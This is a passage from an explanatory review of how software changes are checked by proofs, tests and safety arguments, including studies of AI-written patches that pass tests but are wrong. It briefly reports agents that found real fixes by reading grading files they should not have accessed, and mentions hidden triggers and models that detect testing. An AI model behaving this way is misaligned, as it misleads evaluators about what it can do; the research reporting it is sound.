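Current AI systems use a looser version, in which the feedback is an error message and not necessarily an input. Kamran and colleagues return Dafny's errors to the model and allow up to five attempts. Paraskevopoulou let an AI agent work overnight on a proof about a compiler, using Rocq's error messages to correct itself. Such errors are much more informative than the bare failure message in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment.

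### Proving the change instead of the program

The methods described so far all need a specification. Strichman and Godlin, in *Regression Verification*, accept that programmers will not formally specify industrial software beyond simple statements, so they propose using the old version as the specification. A tool tries to prove that the old and new versions give the same output for every input, and an engineer decides whether each difference it finds is a bug or an intended change.

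Regression verification can be much easier than proving a whole program correct. If a function is identical in both versions, the tool can ignore what the function does and assume only that equal inputs produce equal outputs. The work then depends mostly on the size of the change, not the size of the program. *Regression verification*, by Godlin and Strichman, adds that the problem splits naturally into smaller ones.

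Most changes are supposed to alter something, so proving complete equality is rarely enough. Felsing and colleagues allow two weaker goals. The versions may have to agree only on some inputs, or they may have to differ in a way that the engineer states precisely. The pump needs both. Let *old* be the existing function, which takes a dose per hour, and let *new* also take the unit. For every valid dose d, weight w and concentration c, the requirements are:

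new(d, w, c, per hour) = old(d, w, c)
new(d, w, c, per minute) = old(60 × d, w, c)

The first line requires existing orders to give the same rate as before. The second requires a dose per minute to give the same rate as sixty times that dose per hour. Writing out what each version computes proves both. The old function returns min(d × w / c, 20), and the new one does the same for hourly orders. For a dose per minute, the new function returns min(d × w × 60 / c, 20), which equals the min(60 × d × w / c, 20) that the old function returns when given 60 × d.

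Each of the three faulty candidates breaks one of the requirements. The candidate that always uses the factor breaks the first, and the candidates that omit the factor or skip the cap break the second. The two requirements also preserve the limit of 20 mL/h without stating it, because the old version never exceeded that limit and the new version produces only rates that the old version could have produced.

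A proof of equivalence rules out regressions more thoroughly than any set of regression tests, but it is no better than those tests at finding faults in the old version, because an equivalent new version would have the same faults.

Loops and functions that call themselves need one more idea. Felsing and colleagues give the example of a function f that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and a faster version g that carries a running total s:

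f(0) = 0 and f(n) = f(n − 1) + n
g(0, s) = s and g(n, s) = g(n − 1, s + n)

To prove that f(n) = g(n, 0), it helps to prove the more general claim that f(n) + s = g(n, s) for every s. This is true when n is 0, since both sides equal s. If it is true for n − 1, then g(n, s) = g(n − 1, s + n) = f(n − 1) + s + n = f(n) + s, so it is also true for n. Setting s to 0 gives the result.

The tool found this relation by itself in about three seconds, without being given the formula for the sum. But when the researchers made the example more realistic by simulating numbers too large for the machine, the tool timed out. It handled only programs with whole-number variables, and the longest pair had 53 lines of code in total. Felsing and colleagues did not expect it to work when a programmer replaces one algorithm with a completely different one.

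The more a change is meant to do, the more of its behaviour the engineer has to describe, and the less they can rely on the old version. The method therefore best suits optimisations, clean-ups and narrow fixes. It would be a natural way to check code that an AI model rewrites to make it faster, as in Anthropic's speed test.

### Proofs and tests in Amazon's Cedar

The release process for Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, includes both proofs and tests. Developers use Cedar to write rules about who may do what in an application. One rule might let people edit documents they own, and another might forbid editing documents in the trash. A fault in the program that applies these rules could expose private data in every application that relies on it.

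*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of Cedar's main components, a simple model in 1,673 lines of Lean and the fast production code in 11,579 lines of Rust. The team proves theorems about the model, then runs both versions on millions of random inputs each day and compares the results. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, the team releases a new version of Cedar only if the model, the proofs and these differential tests are up to date.

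One theorem is that Cedar denies a request if any "forbid" rule applies to it, whatever the other rules permit. Another is that a policy that passes Cedar's validator, which checks policies for mistakes before they run, will never cause a type error (such as comparing a name with a number).

The team found four bugs while writing the model and attempting the proofs. One made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed it because it was extremely unlikely to generate such an input, so the advocates of proof are right that random testing can miss bugs. However, random testing found 21 other bugs, many of them in parts that had no model, such as the code that reads policies. In at least one case, the error was in the model rather than the production code.

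The theorems hold for every input, but they are about the model, and only testing connects the model to the code that customers run. Disselkoen and colleagues list a bug that the differential tests missed in the production code for "in", the operation that decides whether a user belongs to a group. The bug's practical consequences are unclear, but it was in a component that the team had modelled. Cedar's release rule therefore gives strong evidence about the design and good but weaker evidence about the production code.

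The team considered writing the production code in Lean, which would have let them prove that it matched the model. They decided against it because few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and faults in the generated code would be hard to trace. They also judged that the tools for proving Rust code directly were not yet good enough. Both judgments date from 2024 and may not hold in the future.

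Cedar also lets its users check their own changes. When someone edits a set of access rules, a solver can test whether the old and new rules allow exactly the same requests, or whether the new ones allow everything the old ones did. This is regression verification for access rules, and it works well because Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for a solver to answer these questions. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports median solving times below 40 milliseconds on eight example applications.

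If the two sets differ, the user gets a specific request that one allows and the other denies. The solver may return an impossible situation, such as a category that contains itself, so producing this request takes some care. Torlak proved in Lean that the translation into the solver's language is correct and that the counterexamples are genuine, assuming the solver itself is correct. The version that customers use is also written in Rust and is tested daily against the Lean version.

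AWS did put proved code into production for a different authorisation engine. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* explains that the team wrote a new engine in Dafny and translated it automatically into Java, because this was more effective than proving the existing Java code correct. They still compared the new engine with the old one on about 10<sup>15</sup> samples from production to make sure the specification matched what the system did.

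## The case that a passed check is not enough for safety

Safety engineers argue that checking the code alone cannot show that a change is safe, even if a proof's specification is right, because harm comes from software, people and their surroundings acting together.

Suppose a developer has proved the infusion pump's dosing code correct, and a nurse replaces an empty bag of dopamine. The old bag contained 1,600 µg/mL and the new one contains 3,200, but nobody updates the concentration setting on the pump. The pump keeps running at 13.125 mL/h, and the patient gets 10 µg/kg/min instead of 5. The proof is still valid because it only covers doses calculated from the concentration the nurse entered. Preventing this overdose depends on how the pharmacy labels its bags, whether the pump prompts for the concentration after each bag change, and how many other patients the nurse has to look after.

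### Accidents without a coding error

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on software safety for about 40 years, is the best-known defender of this view. She points out that software is an abstraction that can hurt people only through the system it controls, so the same code can be safe in one system and dangerous in another. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe in that rocket, but engineers reused it in Ariane 5, which flew a different path. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 broke up after a number grew too large for the space the code reserved for it.

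Leveson has examined hundreds of software-related accidents and says that none happened because code failed to implement correct, complete and safe requirements. Tests and proofs check code against its requirements, so in her view they would not have prevented these accidents.

Some well-known cases fit her claim. The textbook section *12.2 Safety requirements* describes an Airbus accident at Warsaw Airport in which the braking software worked as specified, but the specification had overlooked a rare situation. The Boeing 737 MAX is a more recent example. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, the sensor gave false readings and the software responded as its designers had specified. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

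Her count is weaker evidence for a general rule. Aircraft and nuclear plants go through extensive testing, which removes many coding errors before they can cause an accident. The accidents that still happen would then come mostly from bad requirements, even if testing had prevented many others. The two kinds of error can also be hard to tell apart. If the pump lacks the factor of 60, an investigator could blame the programmer for a wrong formula, or the hospital for never stating the formula. Leveson says she always finds inadequate requirements behind apparent coding errors, but a broad enough definition of "inadequate" would make that true of any coding error.

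The Ariane 5 failure could be used to argue for or against relying on automated checks. A proof that the number fits in a 16-bit integer would have needed a precondition about the rocket's flight path. The proof would have succeeded with Ariane 4's path but failed with Ariane 5's, so a check could have caught the fault if somebody had thought to give it the new path.

Leveson's claim is also about accidents, and attacks differ because many of the flaws that attackers use are plain coding errors, such as writing outside the allotted memory. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Role, cost, and complexity of software in the real-world* that the cost of major software failures over the last 40 years justifies more work on formal verification. The failures were worth preventing, but a proof might not have prevented every one of them.

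Leveson wants engineers to look for hazards before they write code. Her method, STPA, treats a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. A controller can be a program or a person. Accidents often happen because a controller has a false picture of what it controls, as the pump did after the bag change. Analysts take each command and ask how it could be dangerous. For the pump's command to run at a given rate, they would look for cases like these:

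- The pump does not run when the patient needs the drug, perhaps because the battery is flat.
- It runs when it should not, such as with the wrong bag.
- It starts too early or too late.
- It stops too soon, or keeps running after the order has ended.

Some answers lead to checkable requirements, such as "after a bag change, the pump must not restart until someone confirms the concentration". STPA can therefore make automated checks more useful. But people carry out the analysis, and they cannot show that they thought of everything.

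### Earlier attacks on program proofs

Leveson objects that proofs address the wrong problem. Earlier, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) doubted that anyone should believe a proof about a program at all. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, rework it and use the result elsewhere. Even then mistakes can last, and one faulty proof of the four-colour conjecture (that four colours are enough for any flat map) stood for eleven years. In their view, proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody will read them, so these proofs never go through this process.

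That argument largely no longer holds, because with a proof checker people need to read only the statement it has confirmed. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that a verifier's output for any real system would always be "NOT VERIFIED". The Dafny engine that AWS put into production is a counterexample, though its developers designed it with proof in mind. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think that a proof could carry over to a program that differed by a single line, but regression verification can now sometimes do something close to that.

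Other parts of De Millo and colleagues' paper have aged better. People's wishes are informal and programs are formal, so getting from one to the other takes an informal step that no proof covers. They added that a proof has value only if the program and the specification come from independent sources. When a program fails, programmers often adjust it to suit the specification, or the specification to suit the program, so the agreement between them means less. The same worry arises when one AI model writes both.

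They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which people who believe a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so that any failure is a disaster. Their example was Euclid, a programming language whose designers made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every program written in it to be verified. Necula and Lee later took a similar risk. If their safety policy had left something out, nothing would have stopped a bad packet filter as it ran. Even with a proof of the 20 mL/h limit, a hospital would be wise to keep any separate limit built into the motor.

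In a *Letter to the Editor* answering the paper, Leslie Lamport credits it with excellent observations but says it sets sensible engineers who ignore verification against naive enthusiasts, as if everyone were one or the other. The title of Lipton (2019), *a polemical overreach*, comes from a more recent complaint. Harry Lewis of Harvard had chosen the paper for a book of classics, but a colleague thought it too polemical to include.

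The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that a proof can never guarantee how a program will perform. He reasoned that people can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are abstract, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, which people can learn about only from experience.

Ten computer scientists, including Leveson, replied in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) that Fetzer was attacking a claim nobody had made. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare had made it. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) quotes Hoare's statement that people can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it.

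Barwise, a logician, thought Fetzer had noticed a real confusion but drawn too gloomy a conclusion from it. A proof is about a mathematical model of the computer, and treating the model as the computer is a mistake. But all applied mathematics relies on models, and Barwise considered models of computers better than most.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a shorter refutation. If a specification is true whatever happens, one step of logic proves that any real program on any real machine meets it. So verification is possible, but this kind is useless.

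Paulson (2025) argues in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. Paulson asked a colleague what the developers of seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, still test. They test code that the proof assumes is correct, unverified configurations, speed, and how the kernel works with other software. They even test verified code, to confirm that it does what they intended.

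### Which safety properties a check can state

How much a check contributes depends on how well the property can be translated into a form that a program can test or prove. Some properties translate easily, but others lose something important in translation.

| Property | A form that a check can use | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Every read and write stays inside the memory set aside for it | Very little |
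| Numeric limits | 0 ≤ rate ≤ 20 for every valid order | Whether 20 is the right limit |
| Access rules | The program denies any request that a "forbid" rule covers | Whether the rules let in the right people |
| Secrecy and timing | Runs that differ only in the secret look the same from outside | What an attacker can observe |
| Error rate of a learned component | At most a set number of errors on labelled examples | Whether future cases resemble the examples |
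| Harm to people | None without a model of the people and their surroundings | Whether the model is right, and what counts as harm |

A single bad run is enough to show that a program breaks a memory rule, a numeric limit or an access rule. Access rules are harder to get right because they only approximate which access is appropriate. For example, a hospital clerk who looks up a famous patient out of curiosity may have every permission the rules require.

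Checking that a program keeps a secret usually involves comparing several runs. Suppose the pump unlocks with a four-digit code. The old program always compares all four digits, and a proposed change speeds it up by stopping at the first wrong one. Both versions give the same answer to every guess, so the change would pass a check that proves their outputs are equal. But anyone who can time the response now learns how many of the leading digits were right. They can find the code one digit at a time, in at most 40 guesses (10 per digit) instead of up to 10,000.

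To rule this out, a check can require that for any guess g, and any two codes c and c′ that are both different from g:

time(g, c) = time(g, c′)

Computer scientists call a requirement that compares several runs a *hyperproperty*. A proof tool can combine two copies of the program and analyze them together, much as regression verification does with an old and a new version. The requirement leaves out the case where the guess is right, because any working lock has to reveal that. In practice, "time" often means the sequence of instructions, since the actual delay also depends on the processor.

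Nobody can write a formal definition of a pedestrian, so a check on a learned component that recognises pedestrians has to measure its errors on labelled images. If the component makes no errors on n independent examples, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The trial leaves substantial doubt, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of passing it. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million miles without an intervention. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the result might stop holding if human drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

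Harm to people is the hardest property to specify because it depends on what happens after the software acts. For example, an infusion rate that helps one patient can injure another.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers think automated checks face a more basic limit. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control of advanced AI is unattainable, partly because some questions are incomputable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case. Rice's theorem, from 1953, is the best-known result of this kind about programs. It applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it.

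No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs a rate above the pump's limit of 20. Suppose one could. Take any program M and any input x, and write a new program that runs M on x and then, if M finishes, outputs 25. The new program breaks the limit exactly when M finishes, so the algorithm could tell whether any program finishes on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

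The theorem still allows someone to prove that a particular program stays within the limit. A release check can avoid deciding every case by accepting only candidates that come with a valid proof. Checking a given proof is mechanical and always finishes. Another approach is to restrict the programs, as Necula and Lee did by banning backward jumps.

The drawback is that some safe programs will have no proof. If a reliable proof system could prove every safe program safe, an algorithm could search for a proof while also testing the program on more and more inputs. It would eventually find either a proof or an input that makes the program behave unsafely, so it could decide whether any given program is safe, which is impossible by Rice's theorem.

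Real computers have finite memory, so in theory a program could examine every state, but in practice there are far too many. Leveson cites an estimate of 10<sup>40</sup> states for TCAS, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions.

Haider's standard for complete control is full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. A developer who releases nothing without a proof needs much less. Rice's theorem means this developer would have to reject some good systems, but deciding what to prove is usually a bigger problem.

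### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to bring the surroundings into the proof. They are concerned with AI systems that act in the world, and their approach has three parts:

1. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what its designers are unsure about. It should cover every future effect that matters to safety and, where possible, err on the side of caution.
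2. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would settle the acceptable level of risk by collective deliberation.
3. A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. If neither is possible, it may be an estimate of that limit which improves with more computing time.

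For the pump, a simple world model might describe how quickly patients clear a drug from their blood. During a steady infusion, the concentration rises towards the infusion rate divided by the patient's *clearance*, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each minute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pump never delivers more than 600 µg/min and that every patient clears at least 2 litres per minute. Then the concentration can never exceed 600 / 2 = 300 µg/L. If 300 µg/L is safe, this is a guarantee about patients as well as code. But a patient with a failing liver might clear only 1 litre per minute and reach 600 µg/L. The proof would still be valid for the model, but the model's assumption about clearance would be false for that patient.

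Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger that testers have almost no chance of finding, or a system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. To show what theory can achieve, Dalrymple and colleagues say that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better understanding has reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. This comparison is a good argument for modelling but a weaker one for guarantees, since both figures come from counting bridges that fell.

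Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson says that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. He also argues that proofs of safety for physical systems would be so valuable that, if they were possible, several would already exist. Self-driving cars have had millions of dollars in investment, but none comes with a proof that it will not crash.

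Dickson's other objections are about scale. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, he says, a developer would have to simulate its effect on a human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from a detailed description of the body. Scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

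A reply published with Dickson's article accuses him of attacking a proposal that nobody made. A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens requires only a list of them and a proof that the machine refuses everything on it, not a simulation of a human body. This answers the objection for dangers that people can name in advance, but not for harmful sequences missing from the list. Dickson also holds the programme to a failure rate of zero, although the definition allows limits on probability. His point about models still applies, because those limits are only as good as the model behind them.

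Defenders of formal methods also argue that limited use in the past is a poor guide to the future, because proofs used to be hard to produce and AI is making them easier while also making attackers stronger. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes AI tools for writing verified software but does not think they can replace other work on AI safety. He says some of the biological proposals would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

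In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark wants the law to ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, and he compares this to the rules for selling drugs. The comparison better supports the critics' view that a passed check is not enough, because drug companies get their safety figures from trials on patients, not proofs.

By 2026 the verifier had advanced much further than the other two parts of the programme, world models and definitions of harm. AI agents now write machine-checked proofs about real code, as de Moura's zlib example shows, so the verifier is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. Companies still support their safety claims for general-purpose AI models with tests, monitoring and written arguments. A guarantee looks realistic for a device with a short list of forbidden actions, but remote for a system that deals freely with people.

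### How regulated fields combine checks and arguments

Regulators of aircraft and medical devices ask for the results of checks and an argument for why those results are enough, because they could not wait for complete world models.

An *assurance case* sets out such an argument. It divides a claim about safety into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. For the change to the pump, it might look like this:

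| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The code calculates the right rate for both units | Proof about the old and new versions |
| The motor delivers that rate | Measurements on real pumps |
| Nurses choose the right unit | Trials in a simulated ward |
| The developers have found the serious hazards | Hazard analysis and records of past incidents |

An automated check can settle the claim about the code and may help with the one about the motor, but the other two claims depend on observation and judgement. Since 2014, the FDA has recommended that infusion pump makers submit an assurance case.

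A safety argument can also be badly wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 blamed a careless safety case, written by people who had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A proof checker cannot make that mistake, because its result does not depend on what anyone expects.

DO-178C, a software standard for civil aviation, requires more checking where a failure would do more harm. It has five levels, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (a failure would not affect safety). Developers have to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that cover it. At level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program acts only when a switch is on and a valve is open, the tests must cover the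 case where both conditions are true and the two cases where only one is true.

A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some tests with proofs. They must justify the method and every assumption behind it, and still run tests on the real hardware.

DO-178C starts from requirements that are assumed to be safe. The software developers receive them from a separate assessment of the whole aircraft, which identifies hazards. For MCAS, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds, which did not happen on either of the fatal flights. This is good evidence for Leveson's view, because stricter checks on the code would have confirmed that it met the same bad requirements.

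The FDA's *predetermined change control plans* are the closest these regulators come to an automated release loop. Makers of medical devices usually need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety. In a plan, the maker describes future changes, along with the tests, the acceptance criteria and an assessment of the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release any change that fits the description and meets the criteria without another application. Congress put these plans into law in 2022, and in 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on using them for devices that contain AI.

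Suppose the pump has a learned component that detects blocked tubes. The plan might allow retraining on data from more hospitals if the new version detects at least 98% of the blockages in a fixed test set and performs no worse than the old one for infants. A version that detects only 97% would not be deployed. A version that also detects air bubbles would need a new application, because the plan does not mention them.

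Fixing the criteria early prevents the maker from lowering them to suit a change it wants to release. It also means people judge the risks before any check runs, and the check applies their judgement to each new version. If they forgot a hazard, every version can pass without anyone having looked for it.

### When existing evidence is not enough for the next change

Evidence that justified one release may not justify the next, even if the software hasn't changed. In *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, Goswami (2026) studies which existing evidence an AI agent needs when it returns to a program that earlier agents built and tested. Goswami calls the properties that a change must preserve its *obligations*. An *assurance envelope* is the cheapest set of existing evidence that supports all of them. Written rules specify which conclusions follow from which evidence, and a program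 applies them until they yield no new conclusions. If an obligation still has no support, no envelope exists.

Goswami's examples include two Rust programs that built successfully and passed local checks covering 30 combinations of a state and an event. This evidence was enough for a task concerned only with single steps, but a task concerned with the order of events also needed evidence from 781 sequences of up to four events. One program passed that check. The other failed it, and no selection of its existing evidence could support the task, although it had passed all its local checks. Similarly, a pump might handle "stop", "change bag" and "start" correctly one at a time but go wrong when they happen in that order.

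Some obligations need several pieces of evidence together. In the program IronBlocks, one piece showed that the software recognises an invalid action, and another showed that this verdict controls whether the action goes ahead. Goswami compared the full method with a simpler one that treats any one piece as sufficient. The simpler method accepted one piece alone, even though software can recognise an invalid action and still let it go ahead. It made the same kind of error in 135 of 267 artificial cases. Goswami designed many of those cases to require combined evidence, so the figure does not measure how often the problem occurs in real projects.

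The requirements a program must meet can also change. One version of the game Pong was given a new requirement that the ball's horizontal speed be at least half its total speed. The existing program reached a ratio of only 0.481 but passed all 21 of its old tests. Those tests were still sound, but none of them measured this ratio. A repair raised it to 0.500.

In all these examples, Goswami wrote the obligations and rules by hand, and the method does not search for missing ones. If nobody lists "the pump must ask for the concentration after a bag change", the patient can still receive a double dose even if the evidence for the pump is complete.

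## How often changes that pass their tests are wrong

People who rely on tests expect wrong changes to pass rarely, and less often as the tests improve. Critics expect wrong changes to pass more often as proposers search harder, because a program that tries thousands of candidates may find one that passes the tests for the wrong reason. Most of the evidence comes from automated repair, in which a search program or an AI model tries to fix known bugs and researchers then examine the fixes that passed.

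### GenProg's 55 repairs

GenProg, an early search-based tool for repairing C code, deleted lines or copied them from elsewhere in the same program until every test passed. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012) that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in open-source software for about $8 each.

Three years later, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined GenProg's patches. It distinguished *plausible* patches, which pass all the tests, from *correct* patches, which fix the bug without breaking anything else. GenProg had produced a plausible patch for only 18 of the 55 bugs, and a correct one for two.

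The patches for the other 37 bugs had passed because GenProg's developers ran the tests incorrectly. For libtiff, an image library, the test script checked only whether the program ended without reporting an error, not whether its output was correct.

Most of the plausible patches only deleted functionality. For example, if the infusion pump's air-bubble alarm sometimes sounds when there is no bubble, a patch that removes the alarm passes the test for that bug. It also passes the whole suite unless another test puts air in the tube. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, slightly better than GenProg.

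Today's AI models propose far better edits than GenProg, whose edits were close to random, but researchers still distinguish plausible patches from correct ones. *PatchIsland* (2026) repeats the earlier example, warning that a plausible patch may only suppress a symptom, for instance by removing a critical function. The developers of *DynaFix* (2025), another repair tool, also did not rely on test results alone, and two of them compared every plausible patch with the human developers' fix by hand.

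### Audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench is the best-known test of whether AI agents can fix real software. An agent receives a bug report or request from an open-source Python project, and a program grades its patch with tests that the project's developers wrote. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for fairness.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) identifies two problems with the benchmark's grading. The benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had edited in their own fix, which noticeably inflated the scores. Some patches were also wrong even though they passed all of the developers' tests. Of the patches that were certainly wrong, 36.4% contained faulty changes beyond the fix. An unexpectedly broad patch is therefore suspect, and a check could measure a patch's breadth without knowing what the patch is for.

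Tests can miss a wrong patch in two ways, according to *SWE-ABS* (2026). They may never run the affected code, as would happen if no test gave the pump an hourly order for an infant. Or they may run the code and accept a wrong answer that looks right, as a test would if it accepted any rate from 0 to 20 mL/h. *SWE-ABS* also describes how to strengthen a test suite using wrong patches, much as Meta's ACH uses mutants.

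*SWE-Proof* (2026) found that 26.8% of the agent-written patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified failed newly written tests. A new test counted if the agent's patch failed it and the developers' patch passed. This rule treats what the developers' patch does as the only correct behaviour, so the figure may include patches that handle some unusual input differently but just as reasonably.

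*Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI no longer regards SWE-bench Verified as a good measure of progress, partly because its tests are flawed and partly because models may have seen the answers in training. If they have, a higher share of their patches would be wrong on ordinary software than on the benchmark.

### Asking the maintainers

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the software projects in the SWE-bench benchmark to review 296 AI-written patches, without telling them who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted.

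The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests.

Some rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, but others worked and were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so this result is not a false acceptance rate of 50%. The agents also had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. On the other hand, the maintainers could not run the tests or the usual automated checks during the review, so they may have approved some wrong patches.

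METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found one task where this had happened. The sample is small, but it suggests that these tests accept bad changes more often than they reject good ones.

### Retesting security patches

Security patches provide clearer evidence, because a patch either stops an attack or does not. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 security bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. In addition to the usual checks, replaying the crash and running the existing tests, they ran the agents' patches against hidden tests that the developers had written to accompany their own fixes.

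One of the bugs was in PHP's range() function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints. The call range(9.9, []) crashed because the function treated an empty list as text. The developers corrected the faulty condition. A more defensive patch would raise an error whenever either endpoint is not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's old tests, but the defensive one also rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is supposed to accept, and only the developers' new test detects that error.

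Le and colleagues ran three generations of Anthropic's models on all 112 bugs:

| Model | Patches that stopped the crash | Of those, failed the developers' new test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 | 38 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 41 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 33 (32.7%) |

About 95% of each model's patches passed the existing tests, so those tests were little help. These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary changes. Le and colleagues included a bug only if its developers had written a new test for it, and developers are most likely to do that where the old tests were thin. Also, a patch that removes the danger but breaks a feature, like the defensive one for range(), is a less serious mistake than one that leaves the flaw open.

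Leaked fixes can bias such studies the other way. In separate trials, Le and colleagues saw agents find the real fix through a web search, in the project's version history, and in a folder of grading files they should not have been able to read. The resulting patches were correct, but they make the agents look more reliable than they would be on a new bug.

A patch can also block one attack and leave the same flaw open to another. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that replaying a known input cannot show that the defect has become unreachable. Human developers make this mistake too. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and an attacker could name a file so that it landed outside the intended folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's path begins with the folder's path. If the folder is /tmp/x/target, the check blocks a file that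 would land in /tmp/x but allows one in /tmp/x/target_EVIL, because that path begins with the same characters. The developers closed the gap more than nine years later by comparing against the folder's path plus a final slash.

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks, before release, whether a flaw can still be exploited after a patch blocks the original attack. One AI agent writes an attack and another patches the program until the attack fails. The first agent then tries to exploit the same flaw in the patched program, for up to four rounds. In 41 runs across 101 known flaws, the first agent got past a patch that had already blocked its original attack.

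That 41% is an upper limit on truly different attacks, since nobody checked whether each new attack was more than a variation on the previous one. The agents also used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind current ones. Even so, a loop that stopped at the first blocked attack would have released all 41 patches.

Iranmanesh and colleagues then scored the final patches with attacks that neither agent had seen. A single pass with no attacker blocked all of these attacks for 65 of the 101 flaws, at an average cost of $0.45 per flaw. The full system did so for 76 flaws, at $2.09 each. This supports the defenders of tests, because adding a different kind of check caught real errors at low cost. The other 25 flaws either remained open to a known attack or had no accepted patch.

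### Comparing with human patches

A fair judgement needs a comparison with changes written by people. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, estimated that about 7% of security patches in open-source projects did not fully fix the flaw and about 5% introduced new problems. Iranmanesh and colleagues examined 101 flaws more closely and, for 40 of them, wrote at least one attack that still worked after the official fix. They treat these as candidate gaps, but the projects' developers later closed 14 of them, which suggests that many are real.

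AI patches for difficult flaws still look worse. In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), Mierczuk and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches under various conditions for six serious flaws disclosed between March and May 2026. The official fixes for all six touched several parts of the code. Only 26% of the AI patches fixed the flaw without a security regression or an unwanted change in behaviour. That average includes runs in which the researchers gave the models partly wrong information, and the same two models also graded the patches. The 26% is a share of all patches written, not just those that passed a check, so it is evidence of how well the models write patches.

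The best result for tests comes from *backporting*, the narrower task of adapting an existing fix to an older version of the same software. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) compares two ways of judging backported patches on 45 cases. With a tool called PortGPT, 36 patches blocked the attack and passed the developers' test, and 36 agreed with the reference fix. Thirty-five met both standards, so at most one of the 36 patches that passed the tests was wrong. PortGPT had no test results while it wrote the patches, so it could not have fitted them to the tests. It also started from a correct fix, which must have made most of its candidates good.

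### Faults that do not crash

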